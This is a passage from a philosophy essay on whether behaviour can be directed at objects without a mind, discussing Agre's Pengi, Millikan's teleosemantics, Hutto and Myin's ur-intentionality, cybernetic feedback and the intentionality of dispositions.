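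Their other evidence came from systems that combined quick reactions with planning. Phoenix simulated fighting forest fires. Its bulldozers had reflexes to keep them away from the flames, but a separate planning component coordinated them over several hours. In Navlab, a robot vehicle, a neural network could follow a road but couldn't decide to turn left to reach a destination, so Navlab used a map for that. Some of the same researchers had earlier built indoor robots much like Brooks's, but theirs failed badly outdoors.

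Vera and Simon also disagree with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman about what plans do. Suchman had written that people may plan a route before canoeing through rapids, but abandon the plan and fall back on their skills once in the water. Vera and Simon reply that expert canoeists do follow a rough route, return to it after avoiding a rock, and choose it partly to have fewer emergencies. Their description is more plausible than Suchman's, but it isn't an objection to Agre, who said that people certainly use plans, as one resource among many for deciding what to do.

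Agre also accepted that other tasks might require memory, plans and language. The harder tasks limit how much behaviour deictic intentionality can explain by itself, but they don't show that an agent needs a plan or a map to avoid a wall. Whether it does is a question for experiments and for later research on inner maps and world models.

### The replies of Clancey and Agre

Vera and Simon's paper appeared with several responses in the same journal. In one of them, *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) complained that their definition of a symbol system covers vending machines, cats and people. If so, calling something a symbol system tells us very little about how it works and doesn't help anyone build a better robot.

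Vera and Simon were happy to say that DNA contains symbols, and the breadth of their definition doesn't make it false. But Clancey's objection makes their conclusion less impressive. If any pattern that helps a system respond to something counts as a symbol, it is hard to deny that intelligent action requires symbols, but that leaves open whether it requires anything like a belief.

Clancey also distinguishes representations for the agent from representations for an observer. A map is a representation for the person who reads it. A biologist can treat DNA as a code that carries information about an organism, but the organism doesn't read its own DNA. Clancey thinks that Vera and Simon confuse the two when they call structures in the brain symbols. He accepts that people plan, imagine scenes and talk silently to themselves, and he wants to explain how they do so. He thinks the explanation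 begins with perceiving and moving, which develop together as a person acts.

This distinction causes trouble for Agre too. If the sonar signal represents the wall only for someone studying the robot, perhaps the robot's turn is about the wall only for that person. Agre argued that we can't describe the movement economically without mentioning the cup, but this is a fact about our descriptions. If directedness has to exist for the agent, we need to know what makes something the right kind of agent, and having a mind is an obvious answer.

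Agre published his own reply, *The Symbolic Worldview* (Agre 1993), in the same volume, but he had already answered many of these objections in his thesis. One objection was that Pengi's entities and markers are just variables. Agre replied that we could say so "if we used the word 'variable' so broadly as to border on uselessness". A variable is related to its current value, which is also inside the machine, whereas an entity such as the-bee-I-am-attacking involves a causal relation between the agent and something outside it.

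He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that the image of the screen is Pengi's world model. A retinal image records light intensities from one point of view. It doesn't record which objects are there or how they are related, so it isn't a world model in the usual sense. On why Pengi doesn't keep a better model, he asked, "Why maintain a model when you can look and see?" He also rejected the idea of turning ordinary logic into a deictic system by adding a symbol for "I", because such a symbol doesn't explain how an agent keeps track of anything.

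Another objection was that Pengi didn't really understand the game, since Agre and Chapman had designed its circuits. Agre agreed that "Pengi does not understand what it is doing", but he thought that conventional planning programs didn't understand what they were doing either, because their programmers had specified their goals and the effects of their actions.

The distinction between entities and variables is useful, but it doesn't refute Vera and Simon. They also say that a symbol gives a system access to something outside it. A variable in a robot's program can track a real object if sensors keep it up to date, and then it takes part in the kind of causal relation that Agre describes.

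### Where the two sides really disagree

Much of this dispute is about words. Both sides agree that Pengi has internal markers and signals that help it deal with particular bees, and that it has no stored plan. Vera and Simon call the signals symbols. Agre refuses to call them variables, but he calls his own theory one of deictic "representation", which he describes as the fundamental type. He rejects the habit of calling any data structure a representation without explaining how it relates to the thing it is supposed to represent. Clancey accepts that we can usefully apply "symbol" to words, smoke signals and maps in the brain, as long as we distinguish these ways of representing.

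Peter Slezak's paper *Situated cognition* grants that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims, but argues that they overlooked a reading of the situated view on which it may contain a revolutionary insight. The paper traces the whole debate to puzzles familiar from the history of philosophy and psychology.

One real disagreement is about how much an agent has to store. Agre thinks people rarely need to represent which individual object they are dealing with, or to keep a model of what they can see by looking. Vera and Simon think representations that leave these things out are enough only for simple tasks. Evidence can settle this, and the answer may be different for a walker avoiding a bollard and a driver crossing a city.

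The other disagreement is about what makes an inner state about one thing and not another. Suppose somebody connected Pengi's circuit to a different game, in which falling rocks produced the signals that bees used to produce. The signals inside would be the same, but they would no longer be about bees. What they are about therefore depends on how Pengi is connected to its surroundings, as Agre claims. Vera and Simon say nearly the same thing when they write that perception and movement give a system's symbols their meaning. Yet without its markers, Pengi would have no continuing relation to any particular bee. Agre has a good case that the connection comes first in explaining what inner states are about, but not that there can be directedness without inner states.

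Neither side holds that intentionality requires beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. If Vera and Simon are right, Brooks's robot has inner states that stand for walls, though few people would say it has a mind. So their theory challenges Brentano's thesis as much as Agre's does, unless the robot's directedness comes from its designers.

It may well come from them. When the robot drives into a curtain that its sonar missed, Vera and Simon can say that it had the wrong symbol, and Agre can say that it lost its connection with the obstacle. But the signals and the pattern of interaction are not enough to make this a failure; that also depends on what Brooks built the robot to do.

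## The view that biological function gives behaviour its direction

A frog that snaps at a fly and misses seems to have failed, even though nobody designed frogs as Brooks designed his robot. If natural selection can give a behaviour something to achieve, the behaviour's direction may not have to come from a designer or from the animal's beliefs and desires.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan has developed this idea in the most detail. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* (2021), she imagines a mouse called Amos running across her kitchen floor. Amos is running away from a cat, but also towards a broom, the kitchen clock and London, and away from magnetic north. All of these descriptions are true, and nothing in the movement itself makes one of them the right one.

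Millikan answers that mice have the mechanisms that make them run because running sometimes took their ancestors away from predators. Running towards brooms or large cities did not help those ancestors. So the purpose of the running is to get away from the cat, whatever is in Amos's mind. Anscombe faced a similar problem with the man at the pump, and used his reasons to pick out the descriptions that mattered. Millikan uses evolutionary history instead, which also works for animals that have no reasons to give.

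### How a history of selection makes failure possible

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Larry Wright gave the first developed account of this kind in the 1970s. He proposed that Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. Hearts pump blood, for example, and animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. But some effects that aren't functions also fit this formula. Suppose a man grips a pole and an electric current runs through him, which stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and the grip continues because it does so, but letting the current through isn't its function.

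Later accounts avoid this by requiring that functions come from natural selection. Karen Neander defines the function of an organism's part as whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because a part's function can change. Penguins' flippers, for example, evolved from wings but are no longer for flying.

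On this definition, a thing can have a function it can't perform. A diseased pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. A thing also doesn't have to succeed most of the time. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) points out that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Its function is still to protect the eye, because the rare successes explain why animals have the reflex.

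The frog differs from the river that bends round a rock because rivers don't inherit their courses from earlier rivers that benefited from avoiding rocks.

But having a function isn't enough to make something intentional, in the sense of being about something. A heartbeat, for example, has the function of moving blood but is not about blood. Millikan therefore separates biological purposes from what she calls intentional purposes. An animal has intentional purposes only if it achieves its biological purposes by making and using inner representations.

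Millikan's example of a chameleon suggests how selection can explain a single sidestep, even though none of the walker's ancestors ever met this bollard. A mechanism in the chameleon has the general function of matching its skin to its surroundings, so when the animal moves onto something green, the mechanism has the function of turning the skin green. Learning can create new purposes too. If somebody rewards a person's blinks with a smile, the blinking comes to have the purpose of producing smiles, even if the person never thinks of this.

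Similarly, if people have an inherited or learned mechanism for steering round obstacles, then a distracted walker's step round a bollard has the function of clearing that bollard. On this view, the purpose of the step involves the bollard, whereas on Davidson's theory it does not.

### Signals that describe and direct at once

Anscombe's shopper and detective had separate lists, one of what to buy and one of what was in the bag. Millikan thinks the simplest representations describe the world and direct action at the same time. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

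Millikan's first example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so its content is partly an instruction, roughly "come here now and eat". It can get the chicks fed only if there is food there, so it also has descriptive content, roughly "here's food now". Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to the chick's movement, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food, calling up a desire to eat, and working out what to do.

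A pushmi-pullyu representation is therefore not a belief and a desire joined together. Separate representations of facts and goals are useful only to an animal that can draw inferences from the two together. Millikan concludes that representations that both describe the facts and set a goal are more primitive than either beliefs or desires.

The honeybee's dance is a more precise example. When a bee has found nectar, the angle of its dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar from the hive, so a dance at a different angle represents a different direction. The dance both describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to it.

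Millikan suggests that human perception works this way when we perceive what Gibson called affordances. The walker may see the space to the left of the bollard as a way through. This perception would both represent how things are arranged and guide the walker's steps.

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that this idea, combined with the core of Millikan's theory, implies that all representations are pushmi-pullyu. If he is right, Millikan can't use the category to distinguish a hen's call from an ordinary belief, but simple signals could still describe and direct at once.

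### Burge on action without perception

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argues that action is older and more widespread than representation. A paramecium, which is a single cell, turns its whole body when it eats so that its gullet faces the food. Burge counts this as an action, although he thinks the paramecium perceives and represents nothing. He calls the capacity for such actions primitive agency.

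Burge describes primitive action as functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities. A paramecium's turn qualifies, but the widening of its gullet doesn't, because only part of the organism does it. In larger animals, he excludes muscle spasms and the small jumps our eyes make as we look around. He also excludes shivering and most coughing, which are useful and which we attribute to the whole animal, because they don't normally come from its central capacities.

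Burge distinguishes perception from the "mere" sensory registration of information (*Origins of Objectivity*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). An animal that perceives represents things as they are in its surroundings, rather than just reacting to their effects on its sense organs. The usual sign of this is constancy. For example, a friend walking towards us seems to stay the same size, although the image in our eyes is growing. A paramecium's responses don't require anything like this.

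It is hard to say what central capacities are in an organism with no nervous system. The closest thing a paramecium has to a control centre is its nucleus, but the nucleus helps regulate almost everything that happens in the cell, including processes Burge doesn't count as actions. Burge says he is not offering a definition and that his account is based on examples. This is reasonable, but it means he has little to say to someone who doubts that a paramecium acts.

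Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, defends a similar position about bacteria. He thinks they are too adaptive to be mere machines, but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that cognitive agents have. On his account, agency is a capacity to respond to affordances, and it comes in degrees. Biologists are still divided about which organisms have agency. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), some reject the idea that any organism except humans has it.

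Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of simpler kinds of action. Burge's approach avoids this problem. But his paramecium, like Frankfurt's spider, is an example of action, not intentional action, and he doesn't claim that its turn represents the food. Anyone who thinks the turn is still directed at the food needs a kind of directedness that doesn't involve representation.

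### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have proposed that biological function gives behaviour its direction. Their argument begins with covariation, in which two things vary together. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, so the rings carry information about its age. But the rings can't be true or false, as a state with content can, so covariation alone doesn't amount to content.

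Millikan's account adds biological function. Suppose natural selection favoured a state in the frog because flies reliably cause it and it makes the frog snap. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, quote Hutto and Myin's reply that such a state may only have the function of guiding the animal's responses, and not that of "saying that 'things stand thus and so'". Failing to perform its function need not involve misrepresenting the world, since a heart can also fail without misrepresenting anything.

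Hutto and Myin call this the hard problem of content. They think we could respond either by giving up on explaining minds by natural facts alone or by accepting that the simplest minds have no content. They choose the second option, and hold that content arises only later, with social practices. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* clarifies that Hutto and Myin accept that covariation is a kind of information and fits a naturalistic view of the world, but reject treating it as content.

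In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin keep Millikan's idea that a history of selection directs an animal's activity at particular things, but drop the idea that this gives the animal representations of them. They call the directedness that remains ur-intentionality.

This makes sense only if being directed at an object is different from having content. Steiner (2019) argues in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality* that it is. Two sentences can both be about Venus but differ in content, if one calls it Hesperus and the other Phosphorus. Some philosophers also think that an emotion can be directed at something without having any content. The usual objection is that anyone directed at a thing must be directed at it in some particular way, for instance as Hesperus, and that this way is a content. Hutto and Myin reply that things can look or feel a certain way to a creature without the creature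 representing them as being that way.

Mann and Pain defend Millikan against the hard problem. They agree that covariation plus a function may not be enough for content, but say that this isn't her theory. On her account, content depends on two mechanisms that evolved together, one producing a signal and the other using it. The bees that watch a dance have the function of getting to the nectar, and they can do this only if the dance corresponds to the nectar's location by a certain rule. The dance's content is that the nectar is where the rule places it. If the nectar is somewhere else, the dance is wrong, regardless of how well dances correlate with nectar locations in general.

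Hutto and Myin also seem to require that a state with content represents its object in one way rather than another. Mann and Pain deny that Millikan must meet this requirement, because she has a different explanation of how someone can fail to realise that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

This defence is convincing for bees. A dance can be off by ten degrees or by forty, and it is hard to see what that angle measures other than the dance's inaccuracy. It is less clear that the defence works for animals whose signals lack this structure.

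### The frog and the pellet

Frogs have "fly detectors", nerve fibres running from the eye to the brain that fire when something small and dark moves across the visual field. The frog then flicks out its tongue, and in a pond it usually catches a fly. But if a small metal pellet goes past, the frog will snap at that too.

Millikan can say both that the frog's snap at the pellet failed and that the detector's signal misrepresented the pellet. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was something to eat, so the detector is supposed to fire when food is there. She warns against translating the signal into an English sentence such as "There's a fly here now". That sentence contrasts with "There's not a fly here now" and "There was a fish on Tuesday", and the detector can't produce signals that correspond to these.

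On Burge's account, the snap was an action by the whole frog, and it failed to get food. Whether the frog also made a perceptual error is a separate question, which depends on whether its visual system has the kind of constancies that perception involves. Burge insists that explaining biological success is different from explaining accuracy. A frog might see the pellet accurately, as a small thing moving to the left, and still fail to get food.

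Hutto and Myin hold that the frog's snap failed but that nothing in the frog was false. Everyone in this debate agrees that the snap failed, but they disagree about whether the frog also had an inaccurate state.

Jerry Fodor raised a difficulty for Millikan's answer. The flies that the frog's ancestors ate were small, dark, moving and nutritious. The history of selection is the same whichever of these features we mention, so it doesn't seem to determine whether the detector represents flies, food or small dark moving things. If it represents small dark moving things, the frog was right about the pellet. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls the importance of this problem "hard to exaggerate".

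Millikan replies that we should look at what uses the signal. The frog's feeding system needs food to be there and doesn't benefit from darkness or movement as such. This seems right about the pellet, though it does little to settle whether the detector represents flies or food.

Hutto and Myin seem to face the same difficulty. If a history of selection can't settle what the frog represents, it is unclear how that history could settle what the frog is aiming at. They answer that the problem disappears if we think of basic minds as having targets without specifying them. Asking whether the frog represents its target as a fly or as food assumes that it represents its target as something. Myin also uses the phrase "specificity without specification", which he credits to Ludger van Dijk.

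The reply works for flies and food, because in the pond "fly" and "food" describe the same insects. But pellets are different objects from flies, so either they are among the things frogs aim at when they snap or they aren't.

Part of the trouble is that "target" can mean two things. When someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the paper the target and "cat" the content. In that sense the frog's target was the pellet, and the frog hit it. To say that the frog made a mistake, Hutto and Myin need "target" to mean what snapping evolved to catch. They can get this meaning from the history of selection, but only by arguing, as Millikan does, that catching pellets never helped a frog. Dropping content therefore removes less of the difficulty than they suggest.

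Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The primacy of skilled intentionality*, agree that there is intentionality without content but reject this account of it. They describe it instead as a person's selective openness to many affordances. This description fits the walker better than the frog, because the walker responds to the bollard, the pavement and a companion at once.

### Learning to sing

The neuroscientist Eric Thomson put a harder case to Hutto and Myin in comments on their summary of their book. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go months without singing. When it starts, it sings badly, but its song gradually comes to match the one it heard. Birds that are deaf by the time they begin to practise never learn the song. Thomson infers that the bird's brain stores a representation of the adult's song, compares each attempt with it, and uses the difference to correct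 the next attempt.

Myin replied that hearing the song changes the structure of the bird's brain, which affects how the bird learns later. He thinks structures that correspond to the song can explain this, and that calling them stored information adds nothing. Thomson answered that systematic covariation is information, and that this information has content when an animal uses it for a purpose, as someone uses a map of New York to get around.

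Thomson has the stronger argument here. The frog's detector only triggers a snap, but the young songbird corrects its singing according to how far it falls short of something it heard months before. This correction is hard to describe without mentioning a standard that the bird's song can fail to meet. Hutto and Myin could accept that young songbirds have content without changing their view of frogs. But because songbirds don't have language, Hutto and Myin would then have to give up the claim that content depends on human social practices.

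### Bickhard on failed anticipations

The songbird's mistakes make a difference to the bird itself, whereas the frog's mistake about the pellet may be apparent only to a biologist who knows how frogs evolved. The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard thinks this distinction is crucial. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, he makes much the same point about the frog as Clancey made about symbols in the brain. Only the scientist knows that activity in the frog's brain corresponds to patterns of light, so the correspondence can't give the activity content for the frog.

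Bickhard supports this with an argument about codes. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, but only because people already understand "S" and have agreed to let the dots replace it. A code borrows its content from other representations. If all representations were codes, the lowest level of codes would have nothing to borrow from and so would have no content. This is a good argument against treating all representations as codes, but it is less effective against Millikan, who thinks that a bee's dance gets its content from how bees use it, not from another representation.

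According to Bickhard's alternative, interactivism, an organism's inner states prepare it for certain interactions and set up anticipations of how they will go. When a frog is ready to snap and eat, it anticipates that snapping will lead to eating. If it gets a pellet, the anticipation fails. Because this failure occurs in the frog's own interaction with the world, the frog could in principle detect it and act differently, without anyone having to consult its ancestry.

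Bickhard's *Levels of Representationality* describes a simpler stage without explicit representation. Any system with a goal, even a thermostat, has "functional presuppositions", the conditions under which its way of pursuing the goal will tend to succeed. A spider's web-building presupposes that food flies, though the spider presumably has no belief about this. People have such presuppositions too. Bickhard imagines a man who is so cautious around women that he behaves as if they were dangerous, but who sincerely denies thinking so. The walker's sidestep likewise presupposes that the ground beside the bollard is clear. If there is a hole there, the presupposition is false, whether or not the walker had any belief about the ground.

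Interactivism has a clear advantage over Millikan's account. If a creature exactly like a frog formed by chance, it would have no history of selection, so on her account its snapping would have no purpose and couldn't fail. On Bickhard's account, it could still anticipate eating, and that anticipation could turn out to be false. But Bickhard has to explain what makes an inner state an anticipation of eating rather than just a state that usually precedes it. The rat that stopped pressing a lever once the sugar solution repelled it is a better example than the frog, because the outcome changed what it did next. If the rat really did anticipate something that turned out to be false, its state had a content. Bickhard therefore offers a different explanation of content but does not eliminate it.

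### Whether this directedness is mental

Hutto and Myin regard ur-intentionality as mental. They call the intentional and phenomenal aspects of cognition "the signature marks of the mental", and they write about what they call basic minds. They disagree with most philosophers about whether such minds have content, but they don't present the frog that is directed at flies as mindless, and in that respect they can agree with Brentano.

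Alksnis and Reynolds, in *Revaluing the behaviorist ghost in enactivism and embodied cognition*, also accept a primitive directedness, such as an animal's towards food when it has no concept of a meal. But they draw on Gilbert Ryle, who thought that talk about people's minds is talk about what they are able and inclined to do. If Ryle was right, it is a false choice to ask whether the directedness belongs to the behaviour or to the mind.

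Burge and Fulda depart further from the usual view, because they attribute action to organisms that they think have no perception or cognition. But they don't claim that these actions have content.

For Millikan, thought requires inner representation. An eyeblink has a purpose, but the purpose isn't a thought, because the animal doesn't represent it. If an animal makes an inner map of its surroundings and uses it to get what it needs, Millikan counts the map as a primitive thought, even if it isn't conscious. Millikan says the bee's dance is a representation but not, as such, a cognition, because it takes place in the hive, where other bees can see it, and not inside a bee.

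If Millikan is right, the bee dance is the best candidate so far for non-mental intentionality. It is about the nectar, it can be wrong, and its content comes from how bees evolved to make and follow dances, not from what the dancing bee thinks. But the dance is a signal, unlike a sidestep. The flight that follows is more like a sidestep, and its purpose is to reach the nectar, but on her account it is about the nectar only because the bee is following a representation.

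## Whether a relation can be directed at what is absent, mistaken or described in only one way

Someone can search a drawer for a spare key that never existed, or swerve round a shadow they mistook for a post. Both actions have a purpose and seem to be about something. But a relation has to connect two things, so nobody can kick a ball that doesn't exist. If being directed at something is a relation like kicking, it is hard to see what the search or the swerve could be directed at.

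People who think directedness comes from mental states can say, as they did about Anscombe's hunter, that the search gets its object from the searcher's thoughts. A purely relational view seems to rule out searches for things that don't exist.

The two examples raise different problems. No key affects the hand in the drawer. The shadow does affect the walker, who sees it and goes round it, but a shadow isn't something anyone needs to go round.

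### Purpose as feedback from a goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose by what an object does, leaving aside how it is built. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, which it defines as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has such a goal. A clock doesn't, because it isn't moving towards any final condition, even though people design clocks for a purpose.

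The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. Suppose a machine that follows a light is pointing 10 degrees to the left of it. If each correction is half the error, the error falls to 5 degrees and then to 2.5. But if each correction is 2.2 times the error, the machine ends up 12 degrees to the right, then 14.4 degrees to the left, and its swings keep growing until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients with a damaged cerebellum. When these patients lift a glass of water to their mouths, their hands swing further and further from side to side until the water spills.

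Feedback appeals to defenders of non-mental intentionality because it lets them define error as distance from the goal, without mentioning beliefs. But feedback depends on "signals from the goal", and there can be no signals from a goal that doesn't exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour needs such signals at some time. They allowed that a snake may strike at a frog too fast to correct the strike by what it sees. Their account can therefore allow for a strike at a frog that jumps away after the strike begins, but it doesn't explain how a strike could be directed at a frog that was never there.

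The philosopher Richard Taylor raised the problem of missing goals in 1950. Tugby, in *Teleology*, illustrates it with scientists who search for a chemical element that doesn't exist. Their search has a purpose, but they can't end up in any relation to the element. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Tugby reports that they still believed a machine's purpose is its own and may differ from its designer's. For example, a weapon might persistently pursue people its designer never meant it to kill.

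Israel Scheffler considered dropping the requirement that the behaviour ever reaches its goal, but found that this leads to a "difficulty of multiple goals". If a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out, its crouching fits with its wanting a mouse, but also with its wanting many other things. Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. The baby might have wanted milk, a cuddle or a game, and what happened doesn't settle which.

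### Three replies, tested on the shadow

We could define the goal as whatever would have ended the behaviour. The cat is after a mouse if it would have chased and caught one that came out. Scheffler also imagined a dog that paws at the door of a cave and never gets out, but would have left if the door had opened. This definition doesn't require a mouse to exist or refer to any mental states.

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) describes several counterexamples to defining a cat's goal by what it would do if a mouse appeared. A cat can be waiting for a mouse even if, had one appeared, its owner would have put down some salmon at that moment and the cat would have forgotten the mouse. Adding "provided that its goal doesn't change" makes the definition circular. Adding "provided that nothing gets in the way" requires either a list of every possible obstacle or the trivial claim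 that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't. The definition can also give the cat too many goals, since it would have gone after a bowl of cream as well.

Dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble, raise the same problem. A wire can be live even if it is connected to a device that cuts the power whenever anything touches the wire, so "live" can't simply mean that current would flow on contact. Tugby suggests that having a goal is itself a disposition, or "power", of a complex system. On this view, the goal explains what the cat would do, rather than the other way round. Tugby admits it isn't clear whether a power can be directed at something impossible.

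Defining the goal by what would end the behaviour works fairly well for the spare key, because the search would have ended if the searcher had found one. It doesn't work for the shadow, because the swerve ended once the walker was past the dark patch, and so it succeeded by this definition. It also succeeded if its goal was to avoid a collision. The swerve was unnecessary, but that isn't enough to make it a mistake. People also keep well away from a sleeping dog that would never have woken, and they haven't mistaken it for anything.

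Another reply is that the swerve is directed at a kind of object rather than a particular one. Agre's account suggests this, since the walker is dealing with the-thing-in-my-way, whichever thing that is. The theory of dispositions offers some precedent. Tugby reports that some philosophers take a power's directedness to be a relation between properties, which can hold even if the power never produces its effect.

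This reply gives a better account of the shadow. The swerve is a response to obstacles, and a shadow isn't an obstacle, so swerving at one is a mistake. But dark upright shapes also trigger the swerve, so we have to say whether it is a response to them or to obstacles, as we did with the frog's snap. A function can settle this, but the walker's present relation to the shadow can't. The reply also doesn't help with kinds that have no members, such as unicorns or Tugby's missing element. And it changes the original claim, which was that the sidestep is about this bollard, not about obstacles in general.

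The remaining reply restricts the claim to objects that are present. On this view, an ordinary sidestep is about the bollard, and a swerve round a shadow is about the shadow or about nothing. Gareth Evans similarly argued that some thoughts depend on their objects. Young (2012), in *Grounding Mental Content*, rejects his arguments, partly because it seems that any thought could turn out to be empty. That objection has less force against a claim about actions, since grasping a mug obviously requires a mug.

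A more serious objection is that the walker's eyes and legs may do the same thing in both cases. Whatever explains the swerve round the shadow should then also explain the sidestep round the bollard, so the relation to the bollard would explain nothing. But the same movements can belong to different actions. Closing a hand, for example, is part of a handshake only if it closes on another hand. The relation to the bollard also explains why the walker would have stepped further to the left if the bollard had been wider, which the movements alone don't explain.

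The best option is to combine the last two replies. A sidestep is about a particular bollard only if a bollard is guiding it. A swerve round a shadow is about no particular obstacle, but it is a mistake because the response has the function of dealing with obstacles. This position is coherent, but it implies that a relation between agent and object can't account for error by itself. The search for the spare key also still has to be explained by the searcher's thoughts.

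### Whether it matters how we describe the bollard

Suppose the bollard is the oldest in the city. If the walker avoided the bollard, they avoided the oldest bollard in the city, whether or not they knew its age. "Avoid" is like "kick" in this respect, so the sidestep fails the test of being directed at its object under only one description.

The choice of description matters once we mention the walker's purpose. The walker stepped aside in order to avoid a bollard, but not in order to avoid the oldest bollard in the city. The choice of description can matter for reasons that have nothing to do with thought, although Brentano's defenders will say that it matters here because the walker had a thought about a bollard but none about its age.

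How a thing is described matters in any explanation that cites a cause. A river bends because the rock in its way is solid, not because that rock is the oldest in the valley, even if both are true. The river isn't about the rock, so this sensitivity to description in a causal explanation is no evidence of aboutness.

Functions are selective in a different way. Imagine a building in which all the walls are green and nothing else is. The sonar robot turns in order to avoid walls, not green things, because its builders wanted it to avoid walls. Natural selection can play the builders' role for an animal, but nothing plays that role for the river.

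Thoughts can be even more selective. In an example of Tugby's, Sapna believes that George Orwell wrote *1984* but not that Eric Blair did, although "George Orwell" was Blair's pen name. Sapna might go to a party to meet Orwell and spend the evening avoiding Blair. This is possible because Sapna has two ways of thinking of the same man. We can't explain it by saying that Sapna responds to one of his properties and not another, or that avoiding Blair has a function and avoiding Orwell doesn't.

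The sonar robot has nothing like this, and neither does a distracted walker's sidestep. The closest example without explicit thought is Agre's mistake with the coffee mug he was using as a paperweight, but two mental representations of the mug could explain that. So an action's function can make it selective between descriptions, but being directed at one thing in two ways, as Sapna is, probably takes a mind.

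### The thermostat and the river

A theory of directedness can also be too broad. Oreffo (2019), in *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality*, points out that plants grow towards the sun and falling objects move towards the centre of the earth. Both are directed in some sense without being about anything.

A thermostat is a harder case. If somebody sets it to 20 degrees and leaves a window open, the room may never get warmer than 15. The thermostat keeps the heating on, so it seems to be directed at a temperature the room never reaches. It also seems able to make mistakes, since a lamp next to its sensor may make it switch off the heating in a cold room.

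The philosopher Fred Adams used the thermostat to solve the problem of missing goals. He argued that a feedback system doesn't need signals from its target because it contains a representation of the target, which in a thermostat is the position of the dial. Tugby doubts that something so simple can literally represent anything. But even if the dial does represent 20 degrees, it does so because somebody turned it there, so the goal seems to be that person's. The human body also keeps itself at about 37 degrees, though nobody set it to do so. If that is the body's own goal, it must come from a function or some other feature of the body's organisation.

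A river passes some well-known tests for goal-directedness, though any good theory is supposed to exclude it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel said that goal-directed systems can reach the same state by different routes and can compensate for disturbances. A river can do both. If a landslip blocks its course, the water builds up until it flows downhill by another route.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, makes the same objection with a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom whichever way somebody pushes it. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring a system to depend on several independent variables. Bedau's counterexample is a steel pendulum that hangs above a magnet. Two independent forces, gravity and magnetism, pull it back to the same point, but adding the magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal. Bedau works through several more versions of the requirement and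 concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without mentioning what is good.

We can exclude the river without going that far, because it has no negative feedback. Nothing in it registers how far it is from the sea and uses the result to correct its course. Rosenblueth and colleagues also required purposeful behaviour to use the object's own energy, whereas gravity drives a river. But they did not keep this boundary very firm. According to Tugby, Rosenblueth and Wiener later seemed willing to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed, though its needle settles in much the same way as a pendulum.

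### Whether sugar is directed at dissolving

A lump of sugar is soluble even if it stays dry forever. Its solubility is a disposition to dissolve, so it seems directed at an event that may never happen. Sugar is also disposed to dissolve in water without being disposed to dissolve in any particular glass of water, which resembles the way intentions can be indefinite.

Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, argue that the usual accounts of intentionality fail to distinguish mental states from the dispositions of lifeless objects. They call this "a quick road to panpsychism", the view that everything has a mind. They conclude that we need a better account of intentionality, not that we should accept panpsychism, and they try to start developing one.

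Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the mark of the dispositional*, agrees that several of the usual tests for intentionality pick out dispositions, including Brentano's test that the object need not exist and Anscombe's test of indefiniteness. But Place concludes from this that intentionality is a feature of dispositions in general, not just of minds. Place (1999), in *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality*, notes that John Burnheim had already claimed, in an unpublished paper, that physical dispositions pass all three of Anscombe's tests.

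George Molnar went further and held that physical powers are literally states of "physical intentionality". On this view, electrons are directed at things in the way that thoughts are, because they have powers such as charge.

Tugby describes several objections to Molnar. One is that a power tends to bring about what it is directed at, while a person can believe something about an object without trying to do anything to it. This objection is good if we compare powers with beliefs, but weaker if we compare them with intentions. Another objection, from Alexander Bird, concerns indefiniteness. The thought that a pint pot is somewhere on the bar is indefinite because it leaves out exactly where. When physicists fire an electron at a pair of slits, nobody can predict where it will land because several outcomes are possible, not because anything has left out a detail.

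Dispositions also fail the test of description. If a glass would break when hit with a hammer, and the hammer is a wedding present, then the glass would break when hit with a wedding present. Place accepts that dispositions fail, but argues that the test applies only to reports of what people have said or might say. That seems too narrow, because the difference between Orwell and Blair affects where Sapna stands at the party as well as what Sapna says.

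If solubility passes some of the tests, the tests are flawed, because a thing can pass them without being about anything. But this doesn't refute Brentano's thesis. To use solubility as a counterexample, we would have to assume that whatever passes the tests has intentionality, and the example of the sugar is a good reason to doubt that. Someone who accepts Molnar's view must reject the thesis, though.

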